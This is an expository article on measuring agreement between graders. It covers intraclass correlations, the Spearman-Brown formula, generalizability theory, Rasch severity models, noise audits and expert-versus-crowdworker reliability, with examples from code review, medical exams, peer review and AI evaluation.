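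For three graders drawn at random from a pool of eight, q averages 1/3 − 1/8, or about 0.21. The error variance for the pull requests is then 0.21 × 1 + 3/3, or 1.21, and consistency is 0.77, which is between the 0.75 for separate graders and the 0.80 for complete overlap.

When the number of graders varies, k becomes the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to submissions with few graders. In a study of parenting that ten Hove and colleagues use as an example, four raters scored about 20% of the parents and a single rater scored each of the others. The average is 1.6 raters per parent, but the harmonic mean is only 1.18. Grading projects often double-check a sample in this way. The sample makes it possible to estimate the ICC, but it does little to improve the reliability of scores given by only one person.

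Standard software often can't handle incomplete data. Stata, for instance, drops any submission that is missing a grader's score. In a follow-up, *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark compared three estimation methods for incomplete data. They preferred maximum likelihood with simulation-based confidence intervals, and they supply code for it. Maximum likelihood finds the variance components that make the observed scores most probable.

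### One grader's reliability or a panel's

The most serious reporting mistake is to quote the ICC of a mean as if it described one grader. Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study by Marjorie Bayes in which 30 observers rated how warm 15 people seemed. Bayes reported a reliability of 0.90, which was correct for the mean of all 30 observers, the variable she analyzed. But she drew conclusions about how a single observer perceives warmth and did not report the reliability of a single observer, which was below 0.30.

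The gap between the ICC for a single grader and the ICC for the graders' mean score widens as graders are added. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 participants rated the same six items for accuracy, and the results table reports an ICC(2,1) of 0.31 and an ICC(3,k) of 0.99. The second figure is higher because it measures the reliability of the participants' mean rating and ignores differences in how harshly they rated. The mean squares in the same table give a single-rater consistency of 0.39, which also ignores those differences, so averaging accounts for most of the gap.

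If a company saw the 0.99 and hired one such person to check its data, most of the variance in that person's scores would be error.

The labels people attach to ICCs make this problem worse. A popular source for them is *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (2016), by Koo and Li. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* gives their cutoffs as poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9 and excellent above 0.9. By these cutoffs, the reliability of the four judges' ratings in the 1979 example ranges from poor to excellent, depending on which form of ICC is used.

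Koo and Li want authors to state the model, whether the ICC is for one score or a mean, whether it measures agreement or consistency, and the confidence interval. *Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017) says that papers in health research often give too little detail about their ICCs. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2009 guidance on patient questionnaires lists the ICC as a key consideration but doesn't recommend how to compute it, according to Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*.

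Ten Hove and colleagues go further and ask researchers to publish all the variance components. A reader who knows that the components are 4, 1 and 3 can calculate every form in the table above, for any number of graders.

The scores must be independent. If graders discuss their differences and then revise their scores, an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) based on the revised scores no longer measures the reliability of separate graders.

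### How many graders are enough?

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 for the reliability of a mean. If r is the ICC of a single grader, then for m graders:

ICC of the mean = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r = 0.50 and three graders, this is 1.5/2, or 0.75, the same result as before. Turning the formula round gives the number of graders needed for a chosen target:

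graders needed = target × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − target))

Reaching an absolute agreement of 0.80 on the pull requests takes 0.80 × 0.50 / (0.50 × 0.20) = 4 graders, and reaching 0.90 takes 9.

| Graders per submission | Absolute agreement of the mean | Consistency of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Adding a second grader raises absolute agreement by 0.17, but adding a fourth raises it by only 0.05. If agreement starts low, it takes many graders to raise it enough. In a worked example from Stata, a single grader's ICC is 0.17, and it takes about 44 graders to reach 0.90.

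The formula's answer is only as accurate as the estimate of r, which usually comes from a small pilot. In Shrout and Fleiss's 1979 example, with six targets and four judges, the 95% confidence interval around the agreement of 0.29 runs from 0.02 to 0.76. They therefore advise planners to use the lower end of the interval in the formula. If a pilot on the pull requests gave an ICC of 0.50 with a lower limit of 0.30, a cautious planner would hire ten graders per submission to reach 0.80, instead of the four calculated from the point estimate.

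The formula also assumes that the extra graders are as good as the first ones and make independent errors. If all the graders share a mistake, such as rewarding tidy formatting, adding more graders won't remove it from the mean score.

### The same graders, a narrower range

Like kappa, the ICC depends on the mix of submissions. Suppose the project starts to filter out weak pull requests before anyone grades them, so that the variance between submissions drops from 4 to 1. The graders are exactly as harsh and as careless as before, with variances of 1 and 3:

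absolute agreement = 1 / (1 + 1 + 3) = 0.20

Reliability was 0.50 before, and the graders have not changed. Their job is harder now because the pull requests are closer in quality, so the same errors hide more of the differences between them. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 now takes 16 graders.

Conversely, more variation in quality between submissions raises the ICC. If someone added some very poor pull requests and some excellent ones, raising the variance between submissions to 16, absolute agreement would be 0.80. An organiser can therefore get a high ICC by testing graders on an unusually mixed set of work, but that ICC can't be carried over to a set of submissions of similar quality.

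For this reason, it helps to report the standard error of measurement beside the ICC. This is the typical size of the error in a score, in points on the original scale:

standard error of measurement = square root of the error variance

The standard error of measurement for one grader's score, in absolute terms, is the square root of 1 + 3, or 2 points. It is also 2 points for the filtered pull requests, because it doesn't include the variance between submissions. If only the ICC and the standard deviation of the scores are available, multiplying the standard deviation by the square root of (1 − ICC) gives the same answer.

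If the errors follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of single scores on a 20-point scale fall within 2 points of the pull request's true score, meaning the average score that all possible graders would give it. About 95% fall within 4 points. Two graders who score the same pull request will differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in twenty. Averaging four graders' scores reduces the standard error from 2 points to 1.

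The standard error is also more useful than the ICC when there is a pass mark. If the mark is 10 and there is a single grader, a pull request with a true score of 11 has about a 31% chance of failing, while one with a true score of 16 has about a 0.1% chance. Ten Hove and colleagues suggest that the standard error may be more informative than an ICC when people interpret scores in absolute terms. They also mention versions of the ICC for a particular pass mark. These are higher when the mark is far from the average score, because few submissions are then close enough to the mark for an error to change the result.

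### Adding more sources of error

A score can vary for several reasons besides the grader's severity. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and early 1970s to analyze multiple sources of variation at once, and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard reference. The theory treats each score as a sample from all the scores the submission could have received from other graders, on other days or under other conditions. Each kind of condition, such as the grader or the day, is called a facet.

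In generalizability theory, the ICC is the special case with a single facet, the graders. Its consistency version is called the generalizability coefficient, and its absolute-agreement version the index of dependability.

An analysis has two steps. The first, a generalizability study, estimates the variance components. Suppose the pull-request graders score everything twice, a few months apart. The researcher can now split the 3 units of "everything else" variance. For example, 1 unit might come from lasting reactions of particular graders to particular pull requests, which appear both times, and 2 units from whatever changed between the occasions. For simplicity, this example assumes that the graders as a group did not become stricter or more lenient between the two occasions.

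The second step, a decision study, uses the components to compare grading plans that nobody has tried yet. Severity and lasting reactions shrink only when more people grade. The changeable part shrinks with the total number of scores, whoever gives them:

error variance = (1 + 1)/graders + 2/(graders × occasions)

With enough money for four scores per pull request, the project has three obvious plans:

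| Plan | Error variance | Absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, four occasions | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| Two graders, two occasions each | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Four graders, one occasion | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Four different graders are the best choice if each score costs the same. A single grader could never get above 0.67, however often they regraded the work, because repetition doesn't remove their severity or lasting dislikes. Repeat grading would make sense only if finding and training another grader cost much more than asking the same one again.

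A decision study can't correct for a source of variation that the first study left out. If all the graders used the same version of a rubric, for example, their scores can't show how much another version would have changed them. Estimates of severity are also imprecise when there are few graders, since even a thousand pull requests scored by three people provide only three examples of severity. Ten Hove and colleagues say that calculating an ICC requires at least two graders per submission, and that estimating it accurately requires at least three.

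## Why do two graders score the same work differently?

Variance components measure how much graders differ, but reducing the differences also requires knowing their causes. A harsh grader, a tired one and one who thinks undocumented code is worthless might all give the same pull request 4 out of 10, and an organiser would need to handle each one differently.

Some causes of disagreement leave a recognisable pattern in the scores. In this invented example, a large panel and four individual graders score the same five code changes out of ten.

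| Code change | Panel average | Severe grader | Grader who avoids extremes | Grader who prizes documentation | Grader who missed a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Second | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Third | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Fourth | 5 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Fifth | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The severe grader scores every change two points below the panel. The grader who avoids extremes matches the panel's average (6.2) and ranks the changes in almost the same order, but the scores have only about a third of the panel's spread. The grader who prizes documentation also averages 6.2, but ranks the changes differently, and the correlation with the panel is only 0.45. The last grader matches the panel on four changes but scores the fifth, which has the bug, five points too high.

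Real graders usually combine several of these habits. Other causes would not show up in this table. It takes repeat grades of the same work to tell whether a grader's standard changes from day to day, and a separate score for each criterion to tell whether one good quality inflates the marks for the others.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, divides disagreement among professionals into three kinds. In its example, two judges each sentence the same ten defendants. One judge may be tougher on average, which the book calls level noise. A judge may also sentence differently when tired or in a hurry, which is occasion noise. The two judges may also rank the ten cases differently, perhaps because the more lenient one is unusually hard on repeat offenders. This is pattern noise, which according to the book is often the largest of the three.

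*Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book's ideas to cancer radiotherapy, gives the arithmetic and counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Each kind of noise is a standard deviation, so its square is a variance component. In the earlier pull-request example, level noise (severity) is 1 point. Pattern noise, which combines lasting reactions with changes between occasions, is 1.7 points, the square root of 1 + 2. System noise is 2 points, the same as the standard error of measurement.

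None of this includes an error that all the graders share. In Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman gives total error as bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error. If the pull-request graders also overrated everything by 1.5 points, their mean squared error would be 2.25 from bias plus 4 from noise, or 6.25.

An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers. In what Kahneman calls a noise audit, people who do the same job judge the same realistic cases, and the organiser measures how much their answers vary. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to vary by about 10%, but an audit found about 55%.

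Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, ran such an audit on questions for testing AI systems, such as whether "He drinks milk" is a plausible statement. They found level and pattern noise both in a laboratory and among crowdworkers. However, their preferred measure of pattern noise is flawed because it calculates how much the spread of labels varies between questions. If people split evenly on every question, the measure would be zero, even though they could hardly disagree more.

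### Severe and lenient graders

A grader with a low average may be severe or may have received weak work. To tell which, an organiser needs different graders' scores for the same submissions. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) used such data from PACES, a practical examination that doctors take to join the Royal Colleges of Physicians in the United Kingdom.

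Each candidate completes seven assessments across five stations, on tasks such as examining a patient's heart or explaining a difficult decision. Two examiners watch each encounter and mark it without conferring, from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass). Both see the same candidate with the same patient, so if one regularly gives lower marks, the difference must come from the examiners. The data covered 10,145 candidates, 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks.

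McManus and colleagues analysed the marks with the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre developed from Georg Rasch's model of test answers. It treats the log-odds of getting one mark instead of the mark just below as a sum:

log(chance of this mark / chance of the mark below) = ability − difficulty − severity − step

Ability is the candidate's, or in our case the quality of the submission. Difficulty belongs to the task or criterion, and severity to the grader. The step is how hard it is to get from the lower mark to the higher one, so the distance from fail to pass can differ from the distance from pass to clear pass. All four are measured in logits, and adding 0.69 logits doubles the odds.

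Pass-or-fail grades have only one step, which we can set to zero. Suppose a pull request has a quality of 1.5 and the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5. For a grader of average severity (zero), the log-odds of a pass are 1.0, or a 73% chance. A grader with a severity of 0.8 would pass the same work 55% of the time, and one with a severity of −0.8 would pass it 86% of the time.

When two graders judge the same submission, its quality and the criterion's difficulty are the same for both, so they cancel out of the comparison. For pass-or-fail grades, only the submissions on which the two disagree provide evidence about their relative severity:

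second grader's severity − first grader's severity = log(number only the first passed / number only the second passed)

In the strong batch of pull requests from the section on kappa, Ana accepted 10 that Ben rejected, and Ben accepted 5 that Ana rejected. Ben's estimated severity is therefore higher than Ana's by log(10/5), or 0.69 logits. The standard error is the square root of (1/10 + 1/5), or 0.55, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.38 to 1.77. Because the interval includes zero, Ben may not be the harsher grader, even after 100 shared pull requests.

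Graders who have never judged the same work can be compared through other graders. If Ana has marked some of the same work as Ben, and Ben some of the same work as a third grader, the software can put all three on one scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. It finds the severities, abilities and difficulties that make the observed marks most probable. But all the graders have to be linked through shared work. If four examiners work only in one city and four only in another, nobody can tell whether the second city has harsher examiners or weaker candidates. One examiner who travels between the cities is enough to link all eight. When McManus and colleagues tried to analyse only two consecutive rounds of PACES, the data fell into 19 unconnected groups. The data from all nine rounds together were connected.

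In PACES, the standard deviation was 0.87 logits for candidate ability, 0.33 for examiner severity and 0.10 for station difficulty. Squaring these shows that candidates accounted for 87% of the systematic variance, examiners for 12% and stations for 1%. A candidate with an even chance of a higher mark from an average examiner would have a 42% chance with an examiner one standard deviation more severe. Severity was roughly normally distributed, so most examiners were neither "hawks" nor "doves". An examiner's severity was also fairly stable. Among examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, separate estimates from earlier and later rounds correlated at 0.60.

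Correcting the marks for examiners' severity would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates: 263 who failed would have passed and 156 who passed would have failed. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, a later paper on the same examination, explains that the effect is small partly because ten examiners see each candidate. A grading project with one contractor per submission has no other graders to offset a severe or lenient one. Severity can also vary much more than it did in PACES. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* describes a 2008 study by Harasym and colleagues of a communication skills examination, in which examiners' severity accounted for 44% of the variation in scores and students' ability for only 10.3%.

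The correction depends on how accurately each examiner's severity is estimated. For a PACES examiner who had seen 50 candidates, the estimate had a standard error of about 0.19 logits, more than half the standard deviation between examiners. After 400 candidates, the standard error was 0.07. The correction also assumes that severity stays the same. McManus and colleagues therefore argue that telling examiners they are harsh or lenient does more harm than good if the organiser plans to adjust the marks, because an examiner who tries to compensate becomes harder to correct for.

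The form of the model that McManus and colleagues used gives each examiner a single severity for all work, so it can't represent an examiner who is harsh only in neurology or only with hesitant candidates. They warn that their reliability figure for candidates, 0.82, may be too high for this reason. The model also can't correct an error that all the examiners make, because it measures each examiner's severity only relative to the others.

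### Graders who want different things

Two graders can agree on every feature of two submissions and still disagree about which is better, because they weight the features differently. Suppose they both give one code change 8 for correctness and 3 for documentation, and another 5 for correctness and 9 for documentation. A grader who gives correctness 80% of the weight prefers the first, by 7.0 to 5.8. A grader who gives it 40% prefers the second, by 7.4 to 5.0. Correcting for each grader's severity wouldn't remove this disagreement, because they rank the two changes in opposite orders.

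*How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Henderson and colleagues in which 30 instructors graded five exam answers. Two of the answers contrasted good reasoning with a correct result. Twelve instructors gave one of these two the higher mark, 13 gave it to the other, and 5 scored them equally.

In a much larger study of the same problem, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 distinguished people to grade 300 papers by first-year college students of widely varying ability. The graders were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers left them to their own standards to find out how educated people disagree when nobody tells them what to look for.

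The 53 graders chose from nine possible grades. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. With that many graders, a few unusual opinions are enough to fill up the scale, so the correlations between graders are a better summary of their agreement. The median correlation between two graders was 0.31, so one person's grades gave only a rough idea of another's. Graders in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

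Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis to find groups of graders whose grades rose and fell together. They found a substantial core of agreement about the general merit of the papers, and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. More than half the variability in the grades came from random variation or the preferences of individual graders.

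A large panel would still have produced very stable averages. If we treat 0.31 as the reliability of a single grader, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.69 for the mean of five graders and 0.96 for the mean of all 53. But a paper with original ideas and terrible spelling would get a middling average, when one group of graders might have praised it and another failed it. The average would be reliable, but it would hide this disagreement, which is the most useful information the graders gave about the paper.

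Later writers on assessment accused the 1961 study of reducing good writing to a short list of factors. Haswell, who once made this criticism himself, argues that Diederich wanted to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences, and that others turned his work into a way to give each paper a single score.

### The same grader on another day

A grader's priorities can't explain why they mark identical work differently the second time, unless those priorities have changed. For example, Messer and colleagues hid a duplicate of one student's program in a second batch, and only 1 of the 22 graders who didn't notice gave both copies the same marks on all four criteria.

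Fatigue and drifting standards are harder to detect, because all graders usually see the submissions in the same order. If the last ten code changes get low marks, they may be worse than the first ten, or the grader may have become impatient. An organiser can tell which explanation is right by giving each grader the same work in a different random order. The average quality is then about the same at every position, so if marks fall steadily with position, the graders have become harsher. The same data can show whether an ordinary submission gets a better mark when it follows a terrible one.

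### Halo effects and middle marks

A halo effect occurs when a grader's impression of one part of the work affects the marks for the rest. A grader who admires an elegant algorithm may also mark the documentation generously without reading it closely. In a 1979 experiment, Chase told people about students' past achievement, then asked them to grade essays with identical content in better or worse handwriting. Those who expected good students gave higher marks, especially when poor handwriting made the essay harder to read.

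A grader's marks for correctness and readability may be highly correlated because of a halo effect, in which the grader's overall impression influences both marks, or because careful programmers write code that is both correct and readable. Comparing two graders helps distinguish these explanations. If correctness and readability really go together, one grader's marks for correctness should predict the other's marks for readability. Suppose that correlation is 0.4, but each grader's own marks for the two criteria have a correlation of 0.8. The excess comes from the graders' overall impressions, so a rubric with separate criteria provides much less information than it seems to.

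Some graders avoid extreme scores, perhaps because a 5 is easier to defend than a 1. They may still rank the work well, but when an organiser averages their scores with those of a colleague who uses more of the scale, the colleague largely determines the final ranking, whether or not the colleague is the better judge.

McManus and colleagues used software that reports a fit statistic for each examiner. The statistic is close to 1 when the examiner's marks vary about as much as the model predicts. An unusually low value means the marks are too predictable, possibly because the examiner sticks to the middle marks. Only 38 of the 1,259 examiners (3%) had a value below 0.5. Most of the examiners with unusual values had seen 50 candidates or fewer, so some of those values may be due to chance.

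### Facts that one grader misses

Graders with identical standards will disagree if only one of them notices a bug. Suppose each grader has a 60% chance of noticing it, independently of the other, and anyone who notices it rejects the code. Two graders will then disagree 48% of the time. They will both notice the bug 36% of the time and both miss it 16% of the time.

In a study of mammograms that Kahneman and his co-authors discuss in their book, some radiologists missed no cancers and others missed about half, while the rate of false alarms ranged from about 1% to 64%. Some of that difference is closer to severity than to noticing, since a radiologist who reports every faint shadow will miss few cancers and raise many false alarms. But a radiologist who both misses more cancers and raises more false alarms than a colleague is worse at telling images with cancer from images without it.

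When one grader accepts a code change and another rejects it because of a bug, an organiser can point out the bug to the grader who accepted it. If that grader then rejects the change, the two never disagreed about standards. If the grader already knew about the bug and thought it trivial, they disagreed about how serious a bug must be to reject a change.

### Vague and contested criteria

When a criterion is the problem, graders disagree mostly on that criterion or on certain kinds of submission, no matter who is grading. "The code should be readable" is vague because graders can't tell from it how unreadable code has to be before it fails. "Every function needs a comment" is clear but contested, since many good programmers think that well-named functions don't need comments. Examples and definitions can fix a vague criterion, but somebody has to choose which view graders should apply when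 a criterion is contested.

Messer and colleagues describe a study in which Bloxham and colleagues asked each of 24 assessors in psychology, nursing, chemistry and history to compare five assignments from their own discipline and name the qualities that distinguished them. The researchers found no consistency in how assessors ranked these qualities, even within a single subject.

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied the sources of disagreement in 134,991 reviews of applications to four Norwegian research funders. They measured how far each reviewer's score, on a scale from 1 to 7, was from the average for that application. Differences between applications accounted for 24.1% of the variance in this distance, and stable differences between reviewers for only 3.1%. Another 55.2% was residual variation. They conclude that disagreement comes mainly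 from ambiguity in the applications and the natural variability of human judgement, and recommend clearer criteria and more structured reviews.

The applications do seem to matter, but the 3.1% does not show that severity is unimportant. If half the reviewers always scored one point too high, half always scored one point too low, and every application got one of each, severity would cause all the disagreement. But every reviewer would always be exactly one point from the average, so that distance would not vary and the reviewers' share of its variance would be zero. The 3.1% therefore can't be compared with the 12% for examiners in PACES, which is a share of the variance in the marks themselves.

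### When disagreement is information

Some disagreement between graders is legitimate. Kahneman limits the word "noise" to unwanted variability, such as when an organisation ought to speak with one voice but its staff give different answers. He told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, and that a team of people with different expertise should make different partial judgements. A security engineer and a technical writer may give a code change different marks because each has noticed a different real strength or flaw.

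Researchers who collect human judgements for AI systems have gone further. In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty called it a myth that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is always bad. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for differences that earlier researchers would have treated as errors. The DICES dataset of 2023 applies this idea by keeping the separate safety ratings that a large and demographically varied group of people gave each chatbot conversation. If people from one background consistently find a reply harmful and others don't, a majority vote would erase that difference.

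The usual reply is that an evaluation still has to produce a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a system or merge a pull request. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is legitimate, and that very high agreement may mean the reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss. But they point out that too much disagreement makes the process unreliable, even if all of it is desirable. They compare the process to a thermometer, which is useless if two readings of the same body temperature differ by 3 °C, however good the reason.

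Both sides can be right, because people can keep the separate grades and still make a decision. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's reply and 30 call it unsafe. The company may decide that 30 is too many, or that it matters only if the 30 include most of the people the reply is about. Either rule is a value judgement that the ratings can't settle. If the company keeps the separate ratings, it can make that judgement openly, whereas if it used a majority vote, it would make the judgement by default. For a code change, the project can decide in advance how much documentation should count, and report separately how graders with other priorities would have scored the change.

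This defence applies only to differences that reflect a real view of the work. It doesn't cover a grader who calls a reply safe on Monday and unsafe on Thursday for no reason they can name, because that inconsistency doesn't reflect a minority opinion to protect.

### Telling the cases apart

Having graders rescore the same work is the best way to start, because it shows how much they disagree with themselves. In the pull-request example, the difference between two scores by the same grader on different occasions has a variance of 4, because each score contributes an occasion variance of 2. The difference between two scores by different graders has a variance of 8, which also includes severity and lasting reactions to particular submissions. Half of the disagreement between graders is therefore occasion noise, which doesn't reflect any stable opinion about the work. To break down the other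 half, an organiser can estimate each grader's severity and subtract it, which leaves the lasting reactions.

Those reactions may be purely personal, or groups of graders may share them. Factor analysis can identify such groups, but some of them may be due to chance. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, analysed 20 people's grades for 38 essays and found considerable general agreement and three weak groups, which they thought might be due to chance. With 38 essays, a correlation of about 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.15, so some graders will seem to share standards by chance. With the 300 papers of the 1961 study, the standard error is about 0.05. A careful organiser would form the groups from half of the submissions and check whether the same people agree on the other half. If they do, the groups probably reflect different standards, and the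 organiser should find out what each group values before averaging their scores.

The graders' written reasons can then help identify the cause. If one grader mentions a bug and the other doesn't, the second may have missed it. If both mention the bug but only one considers it serious, they have different priorities. If they cite the same rubric line to support opposite grades, the rubric is probably vague. Graders should write their reasons before they see anyone else's, because someone who learns that a colleague found a bug may remember having had doubts about the code.

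Graders' reasons are worth reading even when their grades match. Messer and colleagues describe a study of undergraduate dissertations in which Rinne found that examiners could give the same grade for different reasons, and could give different grades after making the same judgement of a dissertation. If two graders both give a code change 6 out of 10, one because of a bug and the other because of its documentation, they agree only by coincidence and may well disagree about the next change.

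## Do experts agree more than novices and contractors?

Experts usually cost more than crowdworkers, so an organiser needs to know what the extra money buys. Experts might agree with one another more often than novices (graders without professional skill in the field) do. Novices' grades might be close to experts' or quite different, and their errors might cancel out or all run in the same direction. Most of the evidence comes from comparing experts with crowdworkers, who are usually novices.

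### How well each group agrees with itself

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication specialists graded the support on 21 questions from four rating schemes. The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58, and the range was 0.11 to 0.84. The experts agreed closely on whether the supporter tried to explore the other person's feelings (0.76), because a grader can look for a question in the text. They agreed much less on whether the supporter communicated an understanding of those feelings (0.29).

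The three experts also co-wrote the study, and one had trained with another, so they may share habits that other experts lack. But they graded after only a brief introduction to the schemes, and Kumar and colleagues think experts who had practised together would agree more.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, found much less agreement among crowdworkers. They tested whether AI assistants help users stay in control of their own decisions, for example by asking what an unclear request means. On Prolific, 468 crowdworkers graded 900 of the assistants' replies, with about five grades per reply. Krippendorff's alpha between one worker and the mean of the others was 0.320. Two individual workers would probably agree less, because a mean varies less than one person's grade. If we treat 0.320 as an ordinary correlation, the figure for two individuals is about 0.20.

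Sturgeon and colleagues suspect the workers knew too little about the subjects or spent too little time. They recommend trying graders with relevant expertise, such as professional educators for replies to students. But no experts graded these replies, so we can't tell whether experts would have agreed more. People also disagree about what it means to support someone's control over their own life, and experts may disagree about it too.

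In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and three English teachers score the same 200 short stories by human writers. They rated each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities, with three ratings per story from each group.

| Human-written stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
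|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, crowdworkers | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Alpha, teachers | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| All three crowdworkers gave the same score | 15.5% | 16.5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| All three teachers gave the same score | 35.5% | 25% | 16% | 5% |

On grammar, the teachers all gave the same score more than twice as often as the crowdworkers did, yet their alpha was no higher. One likely reason is the prevalence problem, since the teachers' grammar scores were bunched near the top of the scale. The crowdworkers' alphas also depended on who took the job. A different set of workers, hired on another day under the same conditions, had alphas between −0.04 and 0.02.

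Experts who judge research papers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who ran the 2021 experiment, compare the two in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They chose the 2021 papers at random, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split the reviewers at random between two copies of the paper. They did not tell the committees that a second copy existed.

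| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Kappa works out at about 0.31 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021, even though each decision came from several people who had discussed the paper. In 2021 the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews by then, so by the Spearman-Brown formula a single reviewer's reliability was no more than about 0.31. This is close to the median correlation between graders who scored student essays without a rubric in the 1961 study by Diederich and colleagues.

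When the organisers asked the senior committee members about the split decisions, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. But in 24 cases, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions. In some disputes, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

More recent data lead to a similar conclusion. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews for another conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025. Its simulation of the NeurIPS design gives almost exactly the disagreement observed there in 2021.

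The NeurIPS experiments included no novices, so they don't show whether expertise improves agreement. Reviewing for a selective conference is also an unusually hard test of agreement, because reviewers must judge a paper's importance as well as its correctness. Still, an organiser who hires experts can't assume they will agree.

### How closely novices match experts

In the empathy study, the median kappa between crowdworkers and experts was 0.33, well below the 0.58 between experts. The 0.33 is the median of the 21 values in Kumar and colleagues' table, but their discussion gives it as 0.20. They also give a range of 0.10 to 0.63, although the highest value in the table is 0.70.

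The comparison should have favoured the crowdworkers, because Kumar and colleagues used the median of the three experts' grades and, for most conversations, the mean of several crowdworkers' grades, both of which are steadier than one person's grade. Training did not eliminate the difference either. For one of the four schemes, the graders were contractors who had up to an hour of training and feedback on 100 practice grades. Their kappa with the experts was 0.51 on whether the supporter had explored the other person's feelings, compared with 0.76 between experts.

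In machine translation, the choice of graders has changed which system ranks first. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compares how crowdworkers and professional translators scored ten translations of the same news texts, on a scale from 0 to 6, for each of two language pairs. Some of the translations were by people and the rest by machines. For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and the human translations second and seventh. The rank correlation between the two groups, calculated from the published rankings, is only about 0.3.

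For English to German, the rank correlation between crowdworkers and professionals is 0.94. The main difference is that crowdworkers ranked one human translation fifth, while professionals ranked it third. Linguists had reworded that translation as much as they could, and Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate. Some of the difference may be noise, since the professionals gave three scores per passage and the crowdworkers gave only one.

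Freitag and colleagues also had professionals mark every error and how serious it was. The resulting ranking differed greatly from the official one in that year's translation contest, WMT. Lack of expertise can't fully explain the difference. The paper's summary attributes the official ranking to crowdworkers, but researchers and translators gave the official English-to-German grades.

According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), WMT now commonly uses error marking by professionals as the gold standard for testing automatic metrics. But professionals don't fully agree with each other. Their pairwise agreement is 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English.

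Karpinska and colleagues also tested whether graders could tell the human stories from 200 written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose stories often strayed from their prompts. For relevance, the teachers gave the human stories 3.82 and GPT-2's stories 2.54. The crowdworkers gave the human stories between 3.46 and 3.71, depending on the day, and GPT-2's stories 3.44.

Some of that gap comes from how the stories were assigned to raters rather than from expertise. The same three teachers scored both the human and the machine stories, so their severity affected both sets equally. Different crowdworkers scored each set, which hid a difference that crowdworkers could see. When the same crowdworkers saw a human story and a machine story side by side, they rated the machine stories 2.70 for relevance and the human stories 3.49.

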